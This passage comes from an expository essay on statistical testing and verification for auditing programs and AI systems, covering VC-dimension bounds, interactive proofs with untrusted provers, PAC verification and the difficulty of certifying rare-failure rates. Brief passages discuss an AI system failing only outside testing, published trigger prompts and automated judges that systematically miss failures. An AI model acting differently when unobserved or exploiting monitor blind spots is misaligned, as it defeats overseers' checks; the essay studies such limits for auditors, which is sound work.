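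The collection must also be large enough that the claim is false for most functions on it. If S contained only 101 points, scorecards over 100 variables could produce every possible function on S, and the auditor would have nothing to reject. Blais and colleagues therefore require a collection at least five times the size of the VC dimension.

An example shows how these conditions force a large sample. Suppose the form asks for 100 numbers, such as income and debts, and the program's decisions on 505 forms in general position are fixed by coin tosses. Real applications come from an unknown pool of these forms. If the pool contains at most 101 of them, some scorecard agrees with every decision in the pool, and the auditor should accept. If it contains all 505, the chance that any scorecard reproduces the coin tosses is below one in 10^40, and for small enough ε the program is almost certainly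 ε-far from every scorecard, so the auditor should reject. The decisions are coin tosses in both cases, so the auditor can't use them to tell the two cases apart and has to estimate how many different forms are in the pool. This takes on the order of N/log N samples for a pool of up to N forms.

For several standard classes, the resulting lower bounds are close to the VC dimension, up to constant factors. The entry for halfspaces includes the 2026 improvement.

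| Class | Random samples needed to test it, unknown distribution | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Unions of k intervals | at least k/log k | k |
| Halfspaces over n variables | n | n |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | at least nk/log(nk) | nk log k |
| Decision trees of size k over numerical inputs | at least k/log k | at least k |

Kearns and Ron found that decision trees are easier to test than to learn, but most of this advantage disappears unless the inputs are uniformly distributed and the tester is allowed to accept somewhat larger trees.

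The bound does not apply to monotone functions because no suitable collection of forms exists for them. Monotone functions can produce every pattern on a collection only if no form in it can be turned into another by changing answers from no to yes. The argument cannot use such a collection, because every function on it is monotone. If a collection contains even two forms where one can be turned into the other this way, that pair can show that a function is not monotone. For 100 yes-or-no questions, the VC dimension is about 10^29, and a tester needs on the order of 2^50 random samples, or about 10^15. That is still infeasible, but it is close to the square root of the number of samples needed for learning.

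### Juntas and the search for relevant variables

The bound also doesn't apply to juntas, because two inputs can rule out a whole set of variables. If two applicants gave the same answers to five particular questions but received different decisions, the program can't depend on those five questions alone. *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent* (Beretta, Harms and Koch, 2025) analyses the obvious procedure, in which the auditor checks every set of k variables against the sample in this way and accepts if at least one set isn't ruled out. An investigator who already trusts that the program uses only k variables, and wants to know which ones, can run the same procedure and report a set that wasn't ruled out.

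The procedure needs the fewest possible samples for either purpose, up to a constant factor, and the number is the same for both. With C standing for the number of ways to choose k variables out of n, it is

(√(2^k · log C) + log C) / ε.

Learning the function takes (2^k + log C)/ε samples. For 20 relevant questions out of 100, leaving out constants and the factor 1/ε, these formulas give about 7,100 samples for testing and just over a million for learning. Most of the samples for learning are needed to find out what the program does with each of the 2^20 combinations of answers, which the auditor can skip. But the auditor can't reduce the number of samples by not finding out which questions matter. In the query-based junta test, an auditor that makes up its own forms can confirm the claim without identifying any relevant questions.

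Using fewer samples doesn't make the calculation practical either, because there are still about 5 × 10^20 sets of 20 questions to check. Beretta and colleagues point out that the running time of any tester for an unknown distribution must grow roughly as n^k if a standard conjecture about computation holds.

Beretta and colleagues regard the gap between one-sided and two-sided error as more informative than the gap between testing and learning, because it shows whether an auditor gains anything by acting on evidence instead of proof. The auditor does gain when the property is that a function outputs 1 on at most k inputs. For juntas it gains at most a constant factor, and the same has been known for halfspaces since 2026. Beretta and colleagues knew of no general principle that separates such cases.

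### What the auditor may choose and what it knows

The lock and key works only because the auditor doesn't know which forms are common. The reference numbers depend on the key, so the two lenders draw their applicants from distributions that the auditor cannot identify in advance. Halfspaces are far easier to test if the auditor knows the distribution.

Suppose each input's variables are drawn independently from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. The auditor draws two inputs, multiplies them variable by variable and adds up the products, which measures how far the inputs point in the same direction. It reverses the sign of the sum if the program gives the two inputs different outputs. Among all functions with a given approval rate, halfspaces have the highest average result, and functions ε-far from halfspaces fall short by an amount on the order of ε². An auditor with query access can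 estimate this average with a number of queries that doesn't grow with n. For uniform yes-or-no inputs, a different method also tests for halfspaces with a number of queries that doesn't grow with n.

Random samples give a much noisier estimate, because two random inputs in n dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the auditor used a new pair for each measurement, it would need on the order of n samples, as many as for learning. *Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) reduced this to about √n by using each input in many pairs. *Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (2018) extends the method to any distribution that looks the same from every direction.

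An auditor who relies on such an assumption has no practical way to check it. Testing whether yes-or-no forms are uniformly distributed takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, or about 10^15 for 100 questions, and no finite sample can establish that a distribution is exactly Gaussian. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies an auditor who may report that the inputs don't come from the expected distribution. If the auditor accepts or rejects instead, the usual guarantee holds whatever the distribution was. The table shows how much data is needed for halfspaces over n variables, for a fixed ε and ignoring logarithmic factors.

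| What the auditor knows about the inputs | Auditor chooses inputs | Auditor receives random samples |
|---|---|---|
| They follow a Gaussian distribution | a constant number | about √n |
| They should be Gaussian, and the auditor may report that they aren't | at most about n^(2/3) | at least about n^(2/3) |
| Nothing | about n | about n |

With a million variables, those powers come to 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000. The √n result no longer holds when its assumptions are slightly relaxed. If the auditor knows only that the distribution is a Gaussian stretched by an unknown amount of at most 1% in each direction, it needs on the order of n^(2/3) samples for small enough ε.

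For other properties, the number of queries this safeguard adds ranges from almost none to exponentially many. A companion paper, *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026), shows that the checklist test, which tests for conjunctions, still needs a number of queries that doesn't depend on the length of the form, whereas an auditor who must give a verdict under every distribution needs about n^(1/3). For monotonicity, about √n queries are enough when the inputs are uniform, but an auditor who must also notice when they aren't needs a number at least exponential in n^(1/4).

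### When the auditor can't make up inputs

Active testing, a model from Balcan and colleagues, falls between letting the auditor choose any input and making it accept whatever arrives, and it suits many practical audits. The auditor can easily draw a large pool of inputs, then requests the outputs for only a few of them. In their example from medical diagnosis, a researcher with a database of patients can order an expensive test for any of them, but can't ask whether a patient would still have the disease if she were ten years older.

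This makes some rich classes easy to test. Suppose a program approves applicants whose age falls within one of d separate ranges. Learning the ranges takes on the order of d outputs. An active tester can instead pick pairs of applicants in the pool who are close in age and check how often the program treats them differently. A program with few ranges has few boundaries, so close neighbours seldom fall on opposite sides of a boundary. The number of outputs the auditor needs doesn't depend on d, though the pool has to grow with d.

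For other classes, active testing gives no advantage over learning. A dictator function copies one of its inputs, as when the lender approves exactly those applicants who answer yes to question 37. An auditor who can make up forms needs only a constant number of queries to test for this. But Balcan and colleagues proved that with n questions, an active tester needs on the order of log n outputs, which is also enough to identify the question. Even if the program tosses coins, each question has a 1/32 chance of matching its decisions on five randomly chosen applicants, so about 31 of 1,000 questions will match all five. The auditor can't rule out that some question decides until it has seen enough outputs to eliminate nearly every question, and that many outputs would also identify the deciding question if there were one.

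### Objectives that could explain any behaviour

Many requirements for AI systems concern what produces the outputs. For instance, a developer might claim that its system pursues an acceptable objective. To treat this claim as a formal property, the auditor would have to define the set of all behaviours that an acceptable objective could produce. The size of that set depends on what the auditor assumes about how well the system pursues its objectives.

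Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the corresponding problem for people. They describe an agent by its policy, which gives its action in every situation. They explain the policy with a reward function, which rates the actions, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

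Suppose the lender's program declines every applicant from one district. It might aim to avoid bad loans but overestimate the risk there, or it might aim to keep the district's residents from borrowing and do so competently. Both explanations give the same decision on every possible form, so even the complete table of 2^100 decisions wouldn't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy, so their result doesn't depend on a shortage of data.

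Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation also fails to settle the matter, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. For example, an agent may want nothing and have a planner that produces its behaviour anyway, or it may greedily maximise a reward for doing exactly what it does. Either description is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner turns any explanation into one of about the same length with the opposite objective. (These arguments are partly informal, since the length of a description depends on the language used to write it.) They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent's rationality or its rewards that observation can't supply.

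If the planner is unrestricted, the theorem implies that every behaviour belongs to the set the auditor wanted to test for. No system is then ε-far from that set, so a tester can accept without asking any questions. This is worse than the scorecard case, because 102 decisions can be enough to refute a scorecard over 100 variables, while no number of decisions can refute the claim about objectives. The comparison with halfspaces is therefore only an analogy. In both cases a claim survives because something can be adjusted to fit the evidence, but a scorecard has a fixed number of adjustable parts and an unrestricted planner has as many as there are situations.

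Economists have measured what happens when they restrict the planner. In *Recovering utility* (2023), the VC dimension of a set of preferences is the size of the largest sample in which some utility function can explain all the choices, no matter what they are. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) applies the idea to people who weigh payments over T periods and discount later ones, and puts the dimension at no more than T + 1. With 12 monthly payments, that makes at most 13. For any 14 choices between payment plans, there is thus some pattern of answers that no discounting model of this kind can explain, and a person who answers that way refutes the model. (VC dimension isn't the only way to measure how refutable a theory is, and *Falsifiable implies Learnable* (2014) proposes measures that its text presents as more direct.)

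An auditor of an AI system might be able to justify such a restriction. Developers know the objective and algorithm they used to train a system, which is more than anyone knows about a person. That information could exclude the absurd planners, though a trained system need not pursue the objective its developers rewarded. None of these theorems shows how much the information narrows the possibilities for a neural network. Santos-Grueiro (2026) likewise argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that passing a finite set of behavioural tests narrows the explanations of a system to a group that all predict the same results, but does not identify which one is correct.

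### Richness and rarity

Many very different programs can obey a prohibition such as "never sends one customer's records to another", because it doesn't restrict anything else they do. But if someone can tell from a single exchange whether the program broke the rule, one bad exchange refutes the claim that the program obeys it. The rule of approving everyone who answers yes to question 1 was of this kind, and 59 random samples were enough to test it even though the set of programs that obey it has an enormous VC dimension.

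A large VC dimension doesn't by itself make a property hard to test. With random samples, the difficulty depends on whether a small sample can contradict the property, and how often it will. One observation can contradict a prohibition of this kind, and two can contradict monotonicity. Contradicting the claim that a function is a halfspace in n dimensions takes n + 2 observations if the points are in general position, and no set of observations can contradict an unrestricted claim about objectives.

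The formula for halfspaces, (n + log(1/δ))/ε, reflects both difficulties. The n comes from richness, since a scorecard with n adjustable weights can fit about n decisions, whatever they are. The 1/ε comes from rarity, since violations may turn up in only a share ε of the applications. For a prohibition, the n disappears but the 1/ε stays. This is a theorem if the auditor can recognise each violation and samples from the distribution that matters. If a program breaks the rule once in ten million exchanges, the auditor will need ten million exchanges on average to see a violation.

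When a claim is too rich, the auditor can ask the developer for a narrower one, such as a scorecard with only ten non-zero weights, or for the right to choose the inputs. Additional random samples help with scorecards only once their number is comparable to n, and they never help with unrestricted objectives. When violations are rare, the auditor needs more samples or a way to find the inputs that cause them, and a narrower claim about the rest of the behaviour doesn't help.

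An auditor can't test the requirement "never lies to a user" just by checking whether statements are accurate, because a false statement is a lie only if the system had reason to know better and meant to mislead. A single exchange can show that a statement was false, but not which of several objectives produced it. If the developer replaces the requirement with "never states a falsehood about an account balance", anyone with the bank's records can recognise a violation, and the only remaining difficulty is that violations are rare. But a system could meet that requirement and still mislead users in other ways.

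## Checking results with help from an untrusted prover

So far the auditor has worked alone, using only the program's answers. In practice the developer is usually available, knows much more about the system and wants it approved. The auditor can't simply believe the developer, but it can ask for information that is hard to find but easy to check.

To test the lender's claim that its program is a scorecard using only random applications, the auditor needs a number of them proportional to the number of questions on the form. But if the lender hands over the points for each answer, the auditor can apply them to 59 random applications and compare the results with the program's decisions. A program that is 0.05-far from every scorecard is 0.05-far from this one too, so the comparison finds a disagreement with probability at least 95%, whether the form has 100 questions or a million. The auditor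 doesn't need to trust the lender, because a scorecard that doesn't fit the program will probably fail the comparison.

In computer science, the prover supplies the information and the verifier checks it. Here, the verifier ends up with a reconstruction of the program that it could not have worked out from 59 decisions.

### Freivalds' check

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without recomputing it. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or 10^9 for n = 1,000. Suppose a contractor delivers a matrix C and claims it equals AB. The verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and multiplies C by r. If the claim is true, A(Br) and Cr are the same. Each of the three matrix-vector products takes n² multiplications, so the whole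 check takes about 3 × 10^6 for n = 1,000.

If the claim is false, AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. The i-th number in A(Br) − Cr is then that entry times r_j, plus terms that don't involve r_j. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of r_j makes the total zero. So each check misses a false claim with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent checks all miss it with probability at most 1/2^20, just under one in a million. The 20 checks take about 6 × 10^7 multiplications, or 6% of the work of recomputing the product.

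Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the contractor's C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the verifier misses the error. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51). Two of the four possible vectors expose the error.

Freivalds' check has no ε. It catches one wrong entry among a million with probability 1/2, whereas a verifier that recomputed randomly chosen entries would have to recompute half a million to do as well. The verifier must choose r after the contractor delivers C, because a contractor who knew r could write a wrong matrix that still gives the right Cr. The verifier also needs its own correct copies of A and B.

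### Is this model nearly the best of its kind?

With a trained model, there is usually no equation to check. Suppose a client pays a company to train a model that predicts which borrowers will repay, because the company has far more data. The client can measure the model's error rate on a few hundred records of its own. Whether a 15% error rate is good for this kind of data depends on how well the other models in its class would have done, and the class may be too large for the client to search.

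Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues called this problem PAC verification in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020). They note that cryptographic methods for checking outsourced computation don't solve it. Those methods can show that the company ran the agreed training program, but the company may have used skewed data, and even a correct run on good data can produce a bad model.

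Let the loss of a model be the share of cases it gets wrong, where the cases come from an unknown distribution. Both parties can draw labelled examples from that distribution. They exchange messages, and at the end the verifier either rejects or outputs a model. A protocol for a class of models has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the prover follows the protocol, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier accepts a model whose loss is within ε of the best in the class.
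- **Soundness:** whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts a worse model than that with probability at most δ.

Soundness must hold even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues also require that an honest prover can do its part with a reasonable amount of time and data.

The verifier can easily estimate the loss of the model it is offered. It is harder to establish that no other model in the class does much better, and Goldwasser and colleagues use a "certificate of loss" for this. Consider models that predict repayment if a borrower's income is at least some threshold t. Suppose that 10% of borrowers earn less than 20,000 and repay, while another 10% earn at least 50,000 and default. If t is 20,000 or more, the model is wrong about everyone in the first group, and if t is lower, it is wrong about everyone in the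 second, so every threshold has a loss of at least 10%. The certificate consists of the two incomes and the claimed share, and the verifier can check it by counting borrowers in its own records.

Learning a single threshold takes few examples anyway, so this certificate saves nothing. The saving appears when a model has a separate threshold for each of d regions. That class has VC dimension d, and learning it takes on the order of d examples for a fixed ε. The protocol for verifying it has five steps:

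1. The prover learns a model h whose loss is at most ε/6 above the best in the class.
2. It prepares a certificate for each region, and the claimed shares add up to a total of ℓ.
3. It sends h, the certificates and ℓ to the verifier.
4. The verifier estimates the loss of h from its own examples, and rejects if the estimate exceeds 2ℓ + ε/3.
5. The verifier checks the certificates against its own examples, and rejects if the claimed shares are too far off.

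The fifth step can take fewer than d examples, even though the prover has made two claims about each region, because the verifier doesn't have to estimate the 2d shares separately. The certificates divide all borrowers into 2d + 1 groups (two for each region, and one for everybody else) and give the share of borrowers in each group. Testing whether a distribution over N groups matches a full description takes only about √N samples. For example, if the description makes all the groups equally common, the verifier can count how often two sampled borrowers fall into the same group. These matches start to appear after about √N draws, as with shared birthdays, and they are more frequent if some groups are larger than claimed.

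A dishonest prover could get a bad model past the fourth step only by claiming a large ℓ, but a false ℓ would probably fail the fifth step. If both steps succeed, then except with small probability, the loss of h is at most 2ℓ + ε/2 and the best possible loss is at least ℓ − ε/4. Together, these bounds imply that the loss of h is at most ε more than twice the best possible loss.

The factor of two arises because the best threshold may be wrong about borrowers on both sides, while the certificate counts only one side. A client who accepts a model with a loss of 15% knows only that no model in the class has a loss much below 7.5%. This weaker guarantee doesn't explain the saving, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that learning to within a factor of two still takes about d/log d examples. A verifier would also need about that many to estimate the best possible loss without a prover.

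To make this saving possible, the honest prover in this analysis uses on the order of d³ examples to prepare accurate certificates, far more than it needs to learn the model.

### When a prover can't help

For another class, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the verifier needs about as many examples as a learner. Suppose every borrower repays, but each model in the class predicts default on exactly half of the roughly d² possible forms, with that half chosen at random. Learning this class takes about d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

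In one situation, all forms are equally common, so every model is wrong half the time. In another, only half of the forms ever occur, and one model predicts repayment on all of them and is never wrong. A dishonest prover in the second situation can act as if it were in the first and offer some other model, which will be wrong at least a quarter of the time. The verifier can expose this only by noticing that forms recur more often than they would if all were equally common, which takes on the order of d examples when there are d² possible forms. With a smaller sample, many models in the class predict repayment on every form in it, so the verifier can't find the perfect one on its own either.

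*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) proves that for every class of VC dimension d, if the distribution can be anything, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. Before this, it was conceivable that log d would be enough for some classes. For a class of VC dimension one million and a fixed ε, learning takes on the order of a million examples and verification at least on the order of a thousand.

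Their argument also compares two situations that a dishonest prover could make the verifier confuse. Both have d equally common inputs, on which the class can produce every pattern of labels. In the first situation, each example's label is a fair coin toss, so every model has a loss of 1/2. In the second, each input has a favoured label that comes up with probability 1/2 + ε, and the model that predicts all the favoured labels has a loss of 1/2 − ε. The verifier can tell the difference only from inputs that come up more than once. Two examples with the same input have the same label with probability 1/2 in the first situation and 1/2 + 2ε² in the second. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ such pairs. A sample of m examples contains about m²/(2d) of them, so m has to be on the order of √d/ε².

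Mutreja and Shafer also give a protocol that nearly reaches this limit. For models that predict repayment if a borrower's income falls in one of d intervals, the verifier needs on the order of √d examples. The accepted model is within ε of the best, without the factor of two.

Companies that train models with today's methods can seldom prove that a model is nearly the best in any class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define a weaker guarantee: the accepted model does at most ε worse than a named algorithm would on average. They show how to verify this for some algorithms that use data only through averages, such as the default rate among borrowers in one region. Their protocol reduces the number of examples needed when these averages divide the possible inputs into few enough groups.

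### Letting the prover answer the verifier's questions

A prover can also make up for a verifier's lack of query access. For example, testing linearity without queries takes about as much data as learning the function. Suppose the auditor has some random forms with trustworthy answers, and the developer will run the program on any form but might lie about the result.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a trick for this case, and *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) turns it into a general method. In the linearity test, the auditor takes a form w whose answer it knows and puts it in a random place among the three forms x, y and x + y. It chooses a second form at random, which determines the third, and asks the developer for all three answers. The forms all look equally random, so the developer can't tell which one the auditor already knows.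 If the true answers break the linearity rule, the developer can hide this only by lying about at least one of them, and the auditor catches the lie with probability at least 1/3.

If the program is 0.05-far from linear, the auditor rejects it in each round with probability at least 0.05/3, so 179 rounds give 95% confidence. The auditor needs 179 random samples whether the form has a thousand questions or a million.

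A prover can sometimes give the verifier a result that the verifier could not have calculated itself. Suppose a program agrees with a certain linear function on 90% of forms. Computer scientists believe that, when the forms are long, nobody can find that function from random samples in a reasonable time. But if a prover names the function, the verifier can confirm the 90% agreement by checking a few hundred random forms.

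The verifier can even be sure that no other linear function fits better. For this function, the share of agreement minus the share of disagreement is 0.8. As in the analysis of the linearity test, the squares of these differences over all linear functions add up to 1, so any other linear function has a difference of at most 0.6, which means agreement on at most 80% of forms. This reasoning fails if the best agreement is only 60%, because the prover might then be withholding a better function. Gur and colleagues deal with that case by dividing the linear functions randomly into groups. The verifier estimates how good the best function in each group is, without identifying it, and compares the estimates with the functions the prover has named. Unlike in the earlier protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the number of random examples the verifier needs doesn't depend on the length of the form.

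A similar result holds for k-juntas when every form counts equally. The honest prover has to find the k relevant questions, so the number of examples it uses grows with log n. The number the verifier uses depends on k and ε but not on n.

Gur and colleagues use the same hiding trick when labels are expensive, for example when a doctor must examine each image. The verifier takes (8/ε)·ln(2/δ) labelled images, mixes them into a much larger set of unlabelled ones and asks the prover to label everything. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it needs 296 labelled images. If the prover mislabels more than ε/8 of the whole set, the probability is at least 1 − δ/2 that it mislabels an image whose label the verifier already has. If the verifier finds no such error, it can treat the prover's labels as nearly correct. The prover also supplies a model and uses an established interactive protocol to convince the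 verifier that no model in the class fits those labels much better.

This works for any finite class. The number of labelled examples required doesn't depend on the class, but the number of unlabelled ones grows with the VC dimension. This doesn't contradict Mutreja and Shafer's limit, because their argument relies on partly random labels, and here each image has one correct label. But the protocol requires an honest prover to do an unrealistic amount of work. To show that no model fits better, the prover may have to evaluate every model in the class, and even the class of checklists over 100 questions is far too large for that. Gur and colleagues regard verification as trivial if the prover has unlimited computing power.

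### Checking a description of the data

In the protocol for regional thresholds, the prover supplied a partial description of the data, and the verifier checked it. A prover could also describe the whole distribution, which would let the verifier calculate the loss of any model. Checking such a description in full is usually infeasible, even if the prover claims only that all forms are equally common.

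The verifier only needs to check that every model in the class has nearly the same loss under the description as on real data, which is less than a full check. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) studies tests of this kind. It fixes a class of yes-or-no functions, called distinguishers, and defines the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in how often any one distinguisher outputs yes under each. The tester must accept if the data follow the described distribution, and must reject if some distinguisher's rates differ by more than ε.

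In one of their examples, the data are the medical features of patients with some disease, and the described distribution is the distribution of those features in the general population. If the distinguishers are small decision trees, the tester looks for a simple rule that picks out a group overrepresented among the patients. It can ignore differences that no small decision tree would reveal. If the distinguishers have VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² samples are enough, regardless of how many combinations of features there are.

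Bun and colleagues find what they call a mild equivalence between these tests and PAC verification. They show how to turn a tester of this kind into a verification protocol in which the verifier needs few examples. They can also turn some verification protocols into testers, but only for a restricted set of distributions. The first conversion gives new protocols for unions of intervals and for unions of rectangles in several dimensions that work for any data distribution.

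### Proofs that somebody else found

Mathematicians have long checked proofs that they could not have found, and some of those proofs now come from AI systems. A recent example is the proof that testing a scorecard takes as many samples as learning one. Chen and colleagues had already proved this for inputs that are arbitrary numbers. They then asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to brainstorm about the problem and pursue the most promising idea. It produced the lock-and-key construction, which they had not expected. The construction also covers yes-or-no inputs, so it proves a stronger theorem.

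The first versions contained errors, which took a few more rounds of prompting to correct. When another author repeated a similar process, the model did not find the proof again, though it found a different and more tedious one. A proof can be checked line by line, and its correctness does not depend on how somebody found it, so this failure to replicate is not a reason for doubt as it would be with an experiment. The authors wrote the published version themselves. The errors in the early versions show that the checking was necessary, and it took people who knew the subject well to notice them.

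Software can do much of that checking. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write a theorem and its proof in full formal detail. A small program then checks that every step follows by the rules of logic.

If Lean accepts a proof, a reader doesn't have to follow the argument or trust whoever wrote it, but still has to judge whether the formal statement is the one its author meant to prove. Suppose somebody formalises a theorem about functions that are ε-far from a property, but mistakenly restricts it to values of ε above 1. No distance exceeds 1, so no such functions exist, and Lean would accept a proof of practically anything about them. Definitions can also differ from ordinary usage, as in Lean's natural numbers, where 3 − 5 equals 0. A careful reader therefore checks the statement, the definitions it depends on, and whether the proof relies on any added axioms. This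 is usually much less work than reading the proof, but the reader has to know what the theorem was supposed to establish.

### What the verifier can't get from the prover

The person who will rely on a claim must specify exactly what it says, or at least be satisfied with the exact version used. "This model's loss is within 0.05 of the best in its class" can be verified because both parties know what would make it false. For a claim such as "this chatbot acts in its patients' interests", the verifier would first have to decide what to compare with what. If the prover decided this instead, it could choose a version it was able to prove.

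The verifier also needs some way to access the data or the system without relying on the prover. In PAC verification, the verifier gets examples from the real distribution. If the company that trained the loan model also picked the client's records, it could leave out the borrowers the model misjudges. The model would then pass even though the client had followed the protocol correctly.

A formal proof about a program needs no data, but somebody has to confirm that the program in the proof is the one in use. A hospital that buys a chatbot with a proof about its code would have to check that the code on its servers matches the code in the proof. If the chatbot runs on the developer's servers and the hospital sees only the replies, the hospital can't check this itself.

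## Why average-case distance misses rare failures

Suppose a hospital wants a program that recommends drug doses but never a lethal one. Its doctors can say exactly which doses are lethal for which patients, and the hospital has its own patient records and runs the program on its own servers. A tester can still approve a program that sometimes recommends a lethal dose, because the theory measures distance as an average over inputs.

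Say the program recommends a lethal dose for one patient record in a million. Its distance from the property is then at most 0.000001, so a correct tester with ε = 0.01 may accept it.

The auditor will almost certainly accept the program. To catch a 0.01-far program with 95% confidence, an auditor needs 299 random records, and the chance that at least one of them exposes the lethal doses is about 0.03%.

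### Searching for a single bad input

In the extreme case, the program fails on one input out of N, and that input is equally likely to be any of them. An auditor that tries q inputs then finds the failure with probability at most q/N, even if it uses earlier outputs to choose later inputs. Until the auditor tries the bad input, the faulty program gives the same outputs as a perfectly safe one, so the auditor tries the same inputs it would have tried on the safe program. It therefore finds the failure only if the bad input is one of those q inputs. If the auditor makes some choices at random, the same argument applies to each possible outcome of those choices.

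A tester has to accept the safe program with probability at least 2/3, so it rejects it with probability at most 1/3. After q queries, it rejects the faulty program with probability at most 1/3 + q/N, where N is the number of possible inputs. To reach the required 2/3, it needs at least N/3 queries. For a form with 100 yes-or-no questions, an auditor who made a billion queries a second for a century would find the one bad combination of answers with probability about 2.5 in a trillion.

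This bound assumes that the auditor has no idea where to look. An auditor who suspects that a dosing program handles newborns badly can test newborn cases first, and may find a failure quickly. Self-correction, which works around bad inputs without finding them, doesn't help here because the right dose for one patient doesn't determine the right dose for another.

### How many clean trials are enough

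Most auditors would accept a low failure rate, which is easier to establish than a failure rate of zero. If a system fails on a share p of uses, and the uses are independent, n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, or about 3. So to rule out a failure rate of p or more at 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 3/p trials without a failure.

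For a rate of one in a million, that means 3 million clean trials. A service that people use a billion times a day would produce 1,000 failures a day at this rate. To rule out more than one failure a day, the auditor would need 3 billion clean trials, as many as three days of full use. For one failure in 1,000 days it would need 3 trillion, or more than eight years of full use. If a single failure turns up during the test, the requirement rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p, even if the auditor is willing to overlook that failure. (Some statistical methods estimate low failure rates without waiting for failures to occur, but they need further assumptions.)

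The calculation also depends on the trials resembling real use. Suppose the inputs that cause failures are 100 times more common after release than in the test, perhaps because somebody published a prompt that triggers the failure. A system with a failure rate of one in a million in the test then fails once in 10,000 uses, which is 100,000 times a day for the same service. To rule out a rate of one in a million after such a change, the auditor would have to show that the rate in the test is below one in 100 million, which would take 300 million clean trials.

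A distribution-free guarantee doesn't solve this problem, because the test inputs must still come from the distribution the system will face in use. An auditor can allow for a difference between the two distributions if it can bound how much more common any input will be in use than in testing. No such bound holds when an attacker knows a bad input and submits it every time, or when the system fails only outside testing.

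### Aircraft, cars and ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10^−9. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a confident estimate.

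Butler and Finelli also examined a method that engineers hoped would shorten the test. Each time a program fails, its developers remove the fault, and a statistical model extrapolates the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

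Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs fix rarer faults and achieve less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't seems to be another long run without failures.

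Littlewood and Strigini also modeled an observer who has no prior opinion of a system and watches it run for t hours without a failure. In their model, the chance that it runs for another t hours without a failure is then one half, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first watch a billion. They concluded that an observer who can only test for a much shorter time must be almost convinced of the system's reliability before the test begins.

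The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. This is the 3/p rule with p = 1.09 × 10^−8. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show the same for the injury rate. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

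One objection is that the test fleet could be much larger than 100 cars. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But putting that many cars on public roads is already a deployment, and it exposes other road users to risk while the evidence is being collected. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would die during those 275 million miles.

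Testing software that runs in a simulator, or only answers questions, puts no one at risk, and a developer can run many copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. In their view, the doubt is then about whether the simulation is faithful and whether whatever judges the results is reliable. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate.

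The second doubt matters a great deal for AI systems because no person can read 3 million conversations, so an automated judge might read them instead. If the judge overlooks half of all failures at random, the auditor needs 6 million clean trials instead of 3 million. If it wrongly reports a failure in one acceptable conversation out of 10,000, people have to review about 300 false alarms from 3 million trials. Both problems are manageable. But if the judge always overlooks a certain kind of failure, the auditor learns nothing about that kind from any number of clean trials.

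### What knowledge of the design can add

The 3/p rule assumes we know nothing about the system before testing it. Strigini and others have since argued that this is unrealistic, because developers take precautions before putting a car on the road, and those precautions justify some confidence in the car before it has been driven.

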